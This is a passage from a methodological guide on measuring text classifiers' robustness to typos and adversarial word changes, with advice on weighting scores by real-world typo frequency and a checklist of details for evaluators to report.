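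Weighting by validity gives less weight to degrees with many invalid texts, but each score still counts the invalid texts as errors. It also ignores how often people write text at each degree, and few ordinary users misspell half their words. An evaluator with a sample of real messages could instead weight the average score at each degree by the share of messages with that many typos, as in the bank example. Unlike RobTest's combined score, the result estimates accuracy in use.

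### What to report

Chen and colleagues recommended in 2022 that researchers state clearly whether they want to expose security problems or evaluate robustness. Readers also need enough detail to understand what the score measures and to repeat the test:

- the classifier's version, including any spelling correction or other processing before it
- the data, the number of texts and the accuracy on unaltered text
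- whose behaviour the altered text is meant to imitate, and any evidence that they write this way
- the attack's software version and settings, including any word list, language model and filters
- what the attacker could see and how many queries each text allowed
- how much of the text changed, and whether the percentage refers to words or characters
- the number of altered versions per text and how many times the evaluator repeated the random choices
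- whether the score is an average or a worst case, which errors it counts, and any weights used to combine results
- how many altered texts people checked, what they were asked and how many texts they found valid

The name of an attack setting may not show precisely enough what access the attack has to the model. Chen and colleagues write that RobTest's rule-based attacks use no information from the model, but according to thunlp's documentation, this mode obtains the model's labels. A report should therefore describe in words what information the attack gets from the model.

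If possible, the evaluator should also publish the altered texts. "The router is 85% robust to typos" could mean many things. A more useful statement, with invented numbers, would be: "We took 2,000 customer messages and made 20 versions of each, with one random keyboard typo per version. The router correctly classified 95% of the originals and 85% of the altered versions. Bank staff checked 200 altered versions without seeing the router's answers and found that 196 kept their original label."
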